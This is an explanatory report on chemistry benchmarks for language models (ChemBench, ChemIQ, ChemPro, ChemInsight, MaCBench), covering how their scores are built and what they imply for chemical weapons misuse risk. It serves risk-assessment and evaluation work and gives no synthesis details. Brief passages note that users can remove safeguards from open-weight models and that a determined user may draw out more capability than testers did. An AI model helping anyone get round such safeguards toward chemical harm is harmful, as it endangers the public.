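# AI progress on chemistry benchmarks and the assessment of chemical misuse risk

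## What chemical misuse risk is and what AI models might change

Chemical misuse risk is the danger that a person, group or state will deliberately use the toxic properties of a chemical to kill or injure people. Governments have dealt with it mainly through the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, and through controls on the trade in certain substances. In the 2020s, developers of large language models also began to address the problem. A language model is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. A model that can help a chemistry student might also help someone planning a poisoning. Developers and outside researchers therefore test these models on chemistry, and scores have risen quickly. Whether the danger has also risen depends on what a chemical weapon is, what it takes to make and use one, and how much an attacker could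 already do without AI.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

The legal definition of a chemical weapon is much wider than the bomb or shell full of poison gas that most people picture. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, covers every toxic chemical and every precursor (a reactant that takes part at any stage in making one), unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical, regardless of its origin or how it is made, that can kill people or animals, disable them temporarily or injure them permanently by interfering with the processes of life. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely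 on toxicity. Munitions and equipment designed specifically to release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even when stored apart from the chemicals.

The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a plain-language guide to the treaty, calls this reliance on intent the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and is not on any of the treaty's lists, but anyone who releases it to hurt people has used a chemical weapon. Similarly, the treaty allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. The condition about quantity helps inspectors check claims about intent, which are otherwise hard to verify. For example, a laboratory that says it does medical research but holds far more of a toxic compound than such research could use does not meet the Convention's terms.

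The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out three Schedules, which determine which chemicals fall under the verification measures of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in bulk. The Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the Annex, and they could hardly serve as one because they still change, even though some entries cover whole families of related compounds. The OPCW says it uses these family entries to avoid naming every substance. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's reference handbook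 contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 new additions to Schedule 1. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an OPCW expert group on AI put the number of potential relatives of known warfare agents in the thousands. Some of these may be similarly lethal, and they fall outside current controls.

Developers cannot rely on lists of controlled chemicals to judge whether a model is dangerous. A filter that blocks only the listed names will miss unlisted substances, and a test that asks only about listed chemicals will miss what the model can do with others. The content of a question also doesn't show why someone asked it. A factory safety officer, an emergency doctor and a would-be attacker may all want to know how a compound harms the body, and the correct answer is the same for each of them. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves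 both legitimate and harmful purposes. The OPCW group's list of possible warning signs of AI misuse includes requests about scheduled or highly toxic chemicals, but only when they have no legitimate purpose. The request itself rarely shows whether it has one.

### Between intent and harm

Chemical weapons could come back through state programmes, through terrorist or other criminal groups, or through lone individuals, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* sets out. These actors start from very different places. A state can employ trained chemists and take over an existing plant, while an individual may have neither colleagues nor a laboratory. The broad stages ahead of them are nevertheless the same:

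- acquisition, which means getting hold of materials and equipment;
- production, at first in a small amount;
- scale-up, the move from that amount to a larger one;
- preparation for use;
- release.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used a similar chain in a study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They also counted the attacker's need to stay safe and undetected. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so an attacker is less likely to get through all the stages than to pass the easiest one.

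Knowledge helps at every stage but is never enough on its own. The OPCW group wrote that making highly toxic chemicals has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down. Chemists use it when a reaction fails or when they scale up a method from a small vessel to a large one. Access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains was also a barrier. The group judged that AI software can now lower the technical barriers to planning chemical syntheses and shorten the time this planning takes.

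According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose language models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone would, and can troubleshoot procedures and supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. The report also cites other experts who think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for beginners. Both views can be right about what models know, but they differ on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge. A related disagreement is whether models help novices, who lack nearly everything, more than trained people, who already have bench skills and would mainly save time.

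### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a toxic substance in a locked store. A capability is something a person or a model can do, such as working out why a reaction failed. Risk is the harm to expect given who might try to cause it, what stands in their way and what would follow if they succeeded. Usage varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the AI model with CBRN capabilities as the hazard, because those capabilities may or may not lead to harm, and treats the release of an agent as the event to worry about. Under that usage too, a path to harm may begin with a capable model, and the risk depends on the rest of the path.

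Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put risk in the form of a product. For each way of causing harm:

**expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each way it could occur. A model's marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. The following example illustrates this using invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

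| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 4 | 5% | 20 | 4 | – |
| Model improves the chance of success | 4 | 10% | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Model encourages more attempts | 6 | 5% | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Model does both | 6 | 10% | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Because the factors multiply, the two effects together add 8 units, more than the sum of the 4 and the 2 that they add separately. Subtracting the risk that exists without the model matters just as much. If an attacker already had a 10 per cent chance of success without the model, perhaps because he is a trained chemist, and the model doesn't change that chance, its marginal risk in his case is zero, however well it answers chemistry questions.

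The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Gupta and colleagues compare a person using a model with a similar person using only public tools, such as an ordinary search engine. If those tools include capable models that anyone can download, a new model of similar ability adds little by this measure, even though AI as a whole may have added a good deal.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of people who would try and the number of times each tries in a year. An AI model might lead someone to try who otherwise never would have, or it might let a determined person try again sooner. Chemistry tests cannot detect either effect, because both concern people's behaviour.

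Two models with identical chemistry scores can carry different risks if they are released differently. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for exposure. They set it at 1 for a model that the public uses through the developer's servers, lower if the developer restricts access, and possibly higher for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and modify.

These formulas are more useful for identifying what one would need to know than for producing a figure. Anterola and colleagues applied them to cyberattacks, using parameter values they describe as illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a numerical threshold, and they did not analyze chemical weapons, which are unlikely to be easier to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the main gap in the evidence for both biology and chemistry is how to get from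 demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates, and that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

### Why quantity matters

Part of the reason for that imbalance is physical. A pathogen can multiply inside its victims and spread between them, so a small release may grow into an epidemic. Wind or water may carry a chemical, but it cannot reproduce, so the amount made and released limits the harm it can do. That limit can still be high, because some compounds injure at very small doses. Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, but they cannot reproduce either, so the same limit applies.

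The worst cases in biology are therefore far worse than those in chemistry, and many evaluators put biology first. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, prioritizes biological threats because of their cost-effectiveness, ease of concealment, potential virulence and capacity to disrupt society, and includes chemical threats for completeness. Developers often assess the two fields together, though some critics object to this.

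The ceiling also changes how the risk formula applies. In their main cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attack, the chance of success, but hold the harm per success fixed. Applying that simplification to chemistry would leave out a good part of the problem, because help with scale-up changes how much of a substance exists, and therefore how much harm a success can do. A general chemistry score might not show the difference between a model that could explain small-scale laboratory work and one that could also solve the problems of larger production.

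A lower maximum harm per attack does not by itself make the expected harm small, since less destructive attacks may be easier and so more frequent. The assessed risk also depends heavily on which attacks are counted. The OPCW's definition of a chemical weapon sets no minimum number of victims. Gupta and colleagues limited their study to scenarios with at least 100 casualties, and the new AI safety laws in California and New York, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than a billion dollars in damage. If a model made small poisonings more common but mass attacks no more likely, the increase would count under the OPCW's definition but could be missed under the other two standards.

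### What the tests can measure

Most of the evidence about models and chemistry comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Researchers often add an expert baseline, the score that qualified people reach on the same tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts the leading models' results as percentages of expert performance on tests that resemble tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It finds that the best models are close to or ahead of the experts on a range of these tests.

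Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with other available resources, such as an internet search. To measure it, researchers have to recruit people, give only some of them the model, and compare the results. They can seldom use the real task, because weapons treaties and national security laws restrict such work and publishing the results could be dangerous. Many studies therefore use a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.

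Safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving users harmful help it is capable of giving. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests or filter its inputs and outputs. In 2025, several major developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Testers sometimes examine a model without its safeguards before release, and that version may answer questions that the public version declines. Safeguards are weaker for open-weight models because users can remove many of them.

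A higher benchmark score is thus direct evidence of capability only on the tasks in the test. It bears on the chance of success only if those tasks resemble the ones that stop real attackers, and it does not indicate how many people will try. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats automated benchmarks as stand-ins for measuring human uplift more directly, useful for making a preliminary estimate and deciding when a fuller evaluation is worthwhile. Because benchmark scores are plentiful and direct studies are rare, risk assessments rely heavily on the scores in practice. How much should a rise in chemistry scores change an estimate of the risk that someone will make and use a chemical weapon?

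## How chemistry benchmarks are built and what their scores mean

A chemistry benchmark reduces hundreds or thousands of answers to a percentage. That percentage depends on the model, but also on where the test-makers found their questions, how they wrote molecules as text, which answers they accepted and which people they chose for comparison. The gap between two kinds of model can therefore vary widely from one test to another. On an early version of ChemBench, a broad test of chemical knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61 per cent, while its o1, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, scored 64. On ChemIQ, which tests whether models can read molecular structures, GPT-4o and two other models running without this kind of reasoning scored between 3 and 7 per cent, while three reasoning models scored between 50 and 57. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence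 of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) reports both results and suggests that ChemBench barely distinguishes reasoning models from others. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results still show how the tests differ.

### Where the questions come from

ChemBench began when a chemist who was training a model wanted to check its progress and found no suitable test, according to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, an account by the project's leader. His newly formed research group then collected and reviewed questions every day. Körner, in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, a news release from the University of Jena, says the benchmark has more than 2,700 questions based on typical chemistry curricula, some on basic knowledge and some on demanding problems.

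A benchmark's mix of topics matters more than its total number of questions. The version that Runcie and colleagues describe had 2,634 questions, about 93 per cent of them multiple choice. Preferences in medicinal chemistry accounted for 1,000 questions and toxicity and safety for 675, together nearly two-thirds of the test. Only 92 questions covered inorganic chemistry, so a model that improved by 20 points only in that topic would have gained less than one point overall.

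Baranwal and Vyas (2026), in *ChemPro*, sorted roughly 4,100 questions into four difficulty tiers by source. The easy questions come from online quizzes, the medium ones from India's national textbooks for grades 9–10, the challenging ones from the textbooks for grades 11–12, and the difficult ones from the 2020–2024 papers of JEE Main, a competitive entrance examination. They checked the source of each question, had experts review it, and used an AI model to look for inconsistencies and duplicates. Because more than half of the questions are difficult, they report results for each tier separately.

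The top two tiers follow the same syllabus, yet models scored 13 points lower on average on the entrance examination than on the textbook questions. Baranwal and Vyas attribute this gap to examination problems that combine several steps, unit conversions and conditions. That is plausible, since the examination adds no new topics. In the lower tiers, the school ordering is a less reliable guide to what models find difficult. All 18 models whose multiple-choice results they list by tier scored higher on the medium questions than on the easy ones.

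Runcie and colleagues used software to generate ChemIQ's 816 questions, in eight categories, from mostly drug-like molecules in a public database. In the simplest questions, the model has to count carbon atoms or rings. In others, it has to find the shortest path between two atoms, give the systematic name of a molecule or predict the product of an undergraduate-level reaction. In the hardest, it has to work out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, a measurement chemists use to determine how atoms are connected.

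Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, had chemists write 203 original questions, mainly in organic chemistry, that a search engine or chemical database would not answer directly. They grouped the questions into 50 bundles, some of which start with an easier problem and move to harder ones that build on it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Source of questions | Form of answer | Human comparison |
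|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | Over 2,700 | Research group, following typical curricula | Mostly multiple choice | 19 chemists |
| ChemIQ | 816 | Software | Short answer | None |
| ChemPro | About 4,100 | Quizzes, school textbooks and examinations | Multiple choice and numerical | Examination results of top students |
| ChemInsight | 203 | Chemists | Free answer | Chemistry students at leading universities |

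Two other tests are also called ChemBench, so a score "on ChemBench" could refer to any of the three. *ChemLLM* (2024) introduced an unrelated ChemBench with 4,100 multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues use the name for a set of eight tasks from 2023 that Runcie and colleagues call ChemLLMBench.

### Writing a molecule as a line of text

Chemists usually draw molecules, but a language model works with text. Most chemistry tests therefore use SMILES, the Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, which describes a molecule by writing down its atoms one after another. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written as CCO, for two carbons followed by an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out because the reader can infer them. Round brackets mark side branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring, as in c1ccccc1 for benzene.

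The walk can start at any atom, so ethanol can be written as OCC as well as CCO. Larger molecules have many valid spellings. Chemistry software can convert all the spellings of a molecule to one standard spelling, the canonical form, which makes automatic marking possible. Without this conversion, a program would mark OCC wrong if the answer key had CCO.

Most chemists don't find SMILES strings intuitive, so the ChemBench team built a web platform that drew the molecules for its human participants, as *Behind the ChemBench Paper* describes. The chemists and the models therefore saw the same questions in different forms.

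### Marking the answers

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark. *ChemLLM* uses it because many earlier chemistry tests scored free-text answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference text, which could reward a false answer written in the right style. But a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options without being able to produce the right one, so Runcie and colleagues avoided multiple choice.

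Benchmarks with numerical answers need a rule for how close an answer must be to count as correct, and ChemPro uses two. Under exact match, the number must equal the reference answer after the rounding that the question asks for. Under the tolerance rule, the two numbers may differ by up to 10 per cent of their average. If the correct answer is 100, the rule accepts anything from about 90.5 to 110.5. Baranwal and Vyas take a tolerance score as a sign of conceptual understanding and an exact score as a sign of precise calculation. However, a wide margin can also accept an answer that is close by chance but was reached by a wrong method. MaCBench, a test with images, is stricter. It normally allows a 1 per cent difference, or 99 to 101 in the same example, and up to 5 per cent on some questions.

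When the answer is a molecule, software converts the model's SMILES string and the reference string to canonical form and checks whether they match. Both ChemIQ and ChemInsight work this way. ChemIQ makes its questions somewhat easier by leaving out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image.

Names are harder to mark because one molecule can have several valid ones. Earlier tests accepted only the name in a standard database. Runcie and colleagues accept any name that the free program OPSIN can turn back into the right structure. Under this rule, reasoning models correctly named 29 to 44 per cent of a sample of drug-like molecules, whereas most earlier models had scored close to zero. GPT-4o named none on the same test under the same rule, so the looser rule does not explain the jump.

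Written explanations have no single standard form, so Hu and colleagues had a second language model score them using the question, a reference answer and a list of key words. This method is cheap and can handle unexpected phrasing, but the model makes some grading mistakes.

### ChemInsight's two scores

Most benchmarks report one number. Hu and colleagues report two, because they wanted to distinguish a model that picks up points here and there from one that can carry a problem through to the end. The scope score is the share of the test's 262 points that a model earns, averaged over eight attempts at every question. The depth score gives extra points for progress within 23 of the 50 bundles, in which the questions build on each other. For each of these bundles:

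**depth points = 2 × scope points earned in the bundle × sin³(π × completion rate ÷ 2)**

The completion rate runs from 0 to 1. Because the sine is cubed, the reward stays small at first and then rises steeply, reaching twice the bundle's scope points at completion. The table below applies the formula to a six-point bundle, assuming the completion rate is the share of points earned.

| Completion rate | Scope points | Depth points | Share of maximum depth |
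|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.1 | 18% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 7.1 | 59% |
| 100% | 6 | 12 | 100% |

Suppose two models each earn six points across two such bundles, the first by completing one and getting nothing in the other, and the second by getting halfway through both. Their scope scores are equal, but the first earns 12 depth points and the second about four.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the ten models Hu and colleagues tested, with 27.8 per cent for scope and 10.7 per cent for depth. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from how depth is scored rather than from failure to finish problems. Hu and colleagues divide depth points by 524, which is twice the total for all 50 bundles, although only 23 bundles can earn any. Even a perfect model would therefore fall short of 100 per cent, and would score 46 per cent if those 23 bundles held a proportionate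 share of the points.

Small differences in depth scores also call for caution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same scope scores, 21.5 and 21.2 per cent, but GPT-5 scored 6.9 per cent on depth and Gemini 5.9. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that GPT-5 engages more deeply with complex problems. But the gap is only about five points out of 524, less than half of what a single completed six-point bundle earns. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that depth scores mostly follow scope scores for now, and they expect depth to become more useful once models earn most of the scope points.

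### What images add

Much chemical information never appears as text. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaCBench, a benchmark that covers such information and uses the ChemBench software for marking. Each of its 1,155 questions comes with an image, such as a table, a patent figure, a hand-drawn molecule, a crystal structure, a photograph of a laboratory or a plot from an instrument. The team took some images from patents and made most of the others, for example by photographing laboratory scenes it had set up.

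The four models in the study, all from 2024, did much better at recognising things than at reasoning about them. They matched hand-drawn molecules to the right SMILES string 80 per cent of the time, but identified how two drawn molecules were related (as mirror images, for instance) only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. They found the highest peak in 74 per cent of X-ray diffraction plots, which chemists use to study crystals, and ranked the three highest peaks correctly in 28 per cent.

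To test whether the images caused the errors, Alampara and colleagues gave the models some of the same information as text. All four then found the highest peak every time. Most of that gain came from Meta's Llama 3.2, which rose from 30 to 100 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 100 per cent with the image. A low score on an image question may therefore reflect difficulty reading the image more than weak chemistry. A text-only test does not measure this weakness, so it will overstate how much a model can help someone who has only a photograph or an instrument's printout.

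### Guessing and chance

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4. For a score of 60 per cent:

**k = (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47**

If a model scores 60 per cent on a test with four options per question, and guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 47 per cent of the answers. Assuming blind guesses favours the model, however. If it can always rule out two of the four options, it will guess right half the time, and the same score means that it knows only 20 per cent of the answers outright. ChemIQ's short-answer questions are much harder to guess. Its makers estimate that a random guess has about one chance in 25 of giving the right number of carbon atoms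 and almost no chance of giving the right name.

Alampara and colleagues subtract the guessing score, a simpler correction that would turn 60 per cent into 35. Either method can change how two scores compare. In MaCBench's questions on tables of chemical compositions, the four models averaged 53 per cent when they saw the tables as images and 72 per cent when they received the contents as text. Random guessing scored 29 per cent on the image version and 63 per cent on the text version, so the models beat guessing by 24 points with images and by only about 9 with text. This task therefore only weakly supports the claim that models handle text better.

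Chance also enters through the choice of questions. A test samples from all the questions that its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. With 280 questions and a score of 60 per cent:

**standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 280) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points**

The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 54 to 66 per cent. Correcting for guessing stretches the scale, so the corrected score of 47 per cent has a larger standard error, of 3.9 points. If two models scored near 60 per cent on separate sets of 280 questions, their scores would have to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because the comparison depends only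 on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Runcie and colleagues use the McNemar test, which compares models in this way.

Scores for single categories are much less certain than overall scores. In ChemIQ's hardest category, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10 of 50 structures, a score of 20 per cent with an interval of about 9 to 31 per cent. The formula for this interval would understate the uncertainty in ChemInsight scores because it assumes that questions are independent, and those in the same bundle are not.

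Some error bars show how much a model's score varies when the same test is repeated. Alampara and colleagues ran their test five times and report this variation. On one task with only ten questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100 per cent with zero variation between runs. This shows that the model consistently answered those questions correctly, but it gives very little evidence of how the model would do on ten new ones.

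### Questions the model has already seen

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions or answers, a model may recall them instead of working them out. This is called contamination, and it makes the model's score higher than its ability warrants. ChemPro is an obvious candidate for contamination because its questions come from published textbooks and examination papers.

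Baranwal and Vyas looked for signs that models had already seen their questions in training. They compared the wording of the questions with other datasets and found six that overlapped. They also tested GPT-4o with truncated, paraphrased and altered questions to see whether it was completing them from memory, and estimated that about 8 per cent might have been exposed. That would have only a modest effect on a score. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 76 per cent on the hardest multiple-choice tier. If it had seen 8 per cent of those questions and answered them all correctly from memory, it would still have scored about 74 per cent on the rest.

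That estimate comes from one model, though, and developers use different training data. Baranwal and Vyas also argue that the entrance examination questions are hard to memorise because they take several steps to solve. This argument is less convincing, because a model can memorise a worked solution as easily as a short answer.

Alampara and colleagues put a canary string in each MaCBench file, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude the file from their training data. It works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the questions without it. ChemIQ has a stronger defence because its makers can generate new questions whenever they suspect that the old ones have leaked. They published the first set together with the models' answers, so later users of ChemIQ would do well to generate new questions. Hu and colleagues relied on original questions,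 which protects against earlier exposure but not against leaks after publication.

Familiarity can help a model even when the exact question is new. Alampara and colleagues counted the search results for the name of each crystal structure in MaCBench. Models tended to do better on structures with more results, even when they only had to count the kinds of atom in the picture. The researchers suspect the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Well-known crystals may also be simpler, which would explain some of the correlation.

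### Same molecule, different spelling

A chemist who understands a structure should give the same answer however someone draws it. Runcie and colleagues tested whether this holds for models by asking some questions twice, once with a molecule's canonical SMILES string and once with a randomly chosen SMILES string for the same molecule. When the task was to find the shortest path between two marked atoms, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini was roughly 40 per cent lower with the random strings at each of its three levels of reasoning.

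The canonical strings always began at one of the two marked atoms, so a model could often estimate the distance from the position of the other mark in the text, without working out the structure. Runcie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may rely partly on such shortcuts. The problem varied by task, and o3-mini named molecules about equally well with both kinds of spelling.

The way a question describes its material can also affect a model's score. Google's Gemini gave noticeably different results on some MaCBench questions when Alampara and colleagues replaced the word "image" with "diagram" or "plot". On several tasks, models improved when the questions avoided technical terms. Both teams tested more than one version of their questions, which shows how much a score depends on the form of the question. A benchmark that uses only canonical strings and one fixed prompt cannot measure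 this effect, and its scores may not hold for users who write their questions differently.

### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For misuse assessment, this underestimate is more worrying than the overestimate caused by contamination, because a determined user may try harder than the testers did.

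The amount of reasoning that testers allow is one of the largest influences on a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 33 and 94 per cent of NMR puzzles with small molecules, depending on how much text it could produce while working towards an answer. Anyone testing it only at the lowest setting would have concluded that it usually failed. Runcie and colleagues avoided this mistake by running the same models at several settings, which also showed them where extra reasoning stopped helping.

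Formatting problems can lower a score just as much. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, often failed to follow ChemIQ's instructions on how to present an answer. When Runcie and colleagues wrote a program to find the answer in its output, the model's score rose from 24 to 50 per cent. The ChemBench team had the same difficulty with scientific notation and Roman numerals, and had to improve its answer-reading software case by case. Refusals can also lower a score, because a model earns no points for a question it declines to answer, even if it could have answered correctly. Alampara and colleagues repeated the question up to five times when they detected a refusal.

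The evidence on whether external tools help AI models is mixed, but they added little on tests built mostly from textbook questions. Körner reports that two AI agents with such tools did worse than the best models on ChemBench. Baranwal and Vyas found much the same for ChemCrow, an agent that gives GPT-4o a set of chemistry programs. On the hardest multiple-choice tier, ChemCrow scored 68 per cent and GPT-4o alone scored 71 per cent.

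Tools should matter more when software can fix the model's weakness. Hu and colleagues gave their models a separate set of 50 simple questions to find the source of their errors. The models converted common names of compounds into correct SMILES strings only 29 to 57 per cent of the time, and differences in handling SMILES accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in overall ChemInsight scores. Standard software or a database does this conversion almost perfectly. A model that fails because it lacks a correct string might do considerably better if it could use an ordinary drawing program, but ChemInsight does not test that combination.

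Averaging also hides a model's best answers. Hu and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and report the mean score, which fairly represents what a user can expect from one attempt. But a user who can recognise a good answer could keep the best of the eight.

### When a model marks the answers

ChemInsight's model judge follows written rules that give full marks for a complete and accurate explanation and at most half marks for a partial one. An answer gets no marks if it introduces a concept that appears in neither the question nor the reference answer, even if the concept is chemically correct. Hu and colleagues meant this rule to stop models from padding their answers, but it can also penalise a chemist's good explanation that takes a different approach from the reference answer. The marking can also be too generous. In one of their published examples, an answer earns full marks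 for covering any one of several key phrases.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be too harsh or too lenient with unusual reasoning. To limit this, they use detailed rules, eight attempts per question, and ordinary software instead of the judge for every answer that is a structure. Repeated attempts average out occasional slips but not a consistent bias, such as always rejecting a certain kind of correct explanation. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with human markers, which readers would need to know. Structures account for most of the differences between models, so the judge's mistakes probably affect the models' scores more than their ranking.

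MaCBench also uses a language model in scoring, but only to extract an answer from the tested model's output when the standard software can't find one. Fixed rules then decide whether the answer is correct, which leaves less room for error than asking a model to assess the chemistry.

### Who the experts were

For ChemBench, the Jena team recruited 19 chemists from among its colleagues, including doctoral students. *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a Chemistry World article on an early version of the study, reported that the models outperformed the chemists in every topic area. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* calls the models "superhuman" on significant portions of the benchmark.

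Almost any chemist taking a test this broad will face questions outside their specialty. A chemist might score 85 per cent in her own field and 35 per cent in each of seven others, for an average of about 41 per cent. A model that scored 65 per cent in all eight fields would have a much higher average, but she would still be the better source of advice on her own subject. ChemBench and ChemPro both report results by topic, which helps, but the human average for a topic still mixes specialists with people who last studied it years ago. For a hard question in one field, the fairest comparison is with people who work in that field.

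Tools further complicate the comparison between models and chemists. According to Körner, the ChemBench team let the chemists use aids such as Google and chemistry programs for part of the test, while the models had to manage without. This answers the objection that chemists never work from memory alone, but it does not settle which condition to use as the baseline, and that choice can reverse the result. Hu and colleagues say that experts and professional software can score close to perfect on ChemInsight's simple conversion questions, which the models often failed.

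The Jena team also asked the models how sure they were. Körner reports that the chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, particularly about chemical structures. An accuracy score does not distinguish an "I don't know" from a confident mistake, although the mistake is far more likely to mislead someone who acts on it.

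The other two human comparisons are weaker. Baranwal and Vyas use the results of the top 100 students in the Indian examinations, who typically score between 97 and 100 per cent in chemistry. Those students are a tiny fraction of the candidates, and they never took ChemPro. Baranwal and Vyas call the figure an indirect proxy and treat it as an upper bound on what the curriculum demands. It is of little use for judging whether a model knows more chemistry than an ordinary student.

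Hu and colleagues report that experts scored 36.3 per cent for scope, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.8 per cent. The experts were chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, and Hu and colleagues do not state how many took part, how long they had or whether they could look anything up. A model that scored higher would have beaten students who lost nearly two-thirds of the points, and it would still be unclear how practising organic chemists would have done.

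## How fast chemistry scores have risen

Between 2023 and late 2026, language models went from failing simple exercises with molecular structures to matching or beating chemists on many written tests. Published results for any one benchmark rarely cover that whole period, because researchers usually test the models available when they write their paper, and by the time the next generation comes out, another team has often written new questions. The most reliable evidence of progress comes from tests on which older and newer models answered the same questions under the same conditions.

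### The same questions, a newer model

ChemBench, ChemPro, ChemInsight and ChemIQ all allow such comparisons.

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench, early version | GPT-4o (2024): 61% | o1 (2024): 64% | 3 |
| ChemPro, hardest multiple-choice tier | GPT-4o (2024): 71% | o1 (2024): 76% | 5 |
| ChemInsight, scope score | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): 21.2% | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): 27.8% | 6.6 |
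| ChemIQ | GPT-4o (2024): 7% or less | o3-mini (2025): 50% or more | At least 43 |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and both o1 and o3-mini within the next nine months, so roughly the same step in model development produced very different gains on different benchmarks. GPT-4o could already answer many of the questions on course material in ChemBench and ChemPro, but it could hardly work with the molecular structures in ChemIQ. Runcie and colleagues found that it counted the carbon atoms in a molecule correctly only 4 per cent of the time, while o3-mini managed 70 to 92 per cent, depending on how long it reasoned. When they asked the models to match the atoms in two written versions of the same molecule, GPT-4o never succeeded and o3-mini succeeded up to 52 per cent of the time.

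The ChemInsight results show steadier progress among models that already reason before answering. Besides the two Gemini models, Hu and colleagues tested several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 earned 14.4 per cent of the points, and its V3.2-Speciale, released at the end of the same year, earned 20.8 per cent.

General science tests are harder to use for this purpose. GPQA, for example, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists with doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's overall score could rise mainly because it improved at physics. Hu and colleagues think models are considerably weaker in chemistry than in subjects such as history or programming. If they are right, a rising score on a mixed test may make models look better at chemistry than they are.

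### Olympiad papers

School olympiads show a similar gap between subjects. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini earned full marks on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. It also lists two AI results for the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, 75.4 and 82.8 per cent, which it describes as good enough for a gold medal but short of saturation.

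The chemistry olympiad does not publish its medal thresholds, so claims about gold medals rest on estimates. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025) derives one from the 2021 theory paper, on which contestants averaged 43.91 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 24.26. If scores follow a normal curve and the top tenth of contestants win gold:

**gold threshold = 43.91 + 1.28 × 24.26 ≈ 75.0 points**

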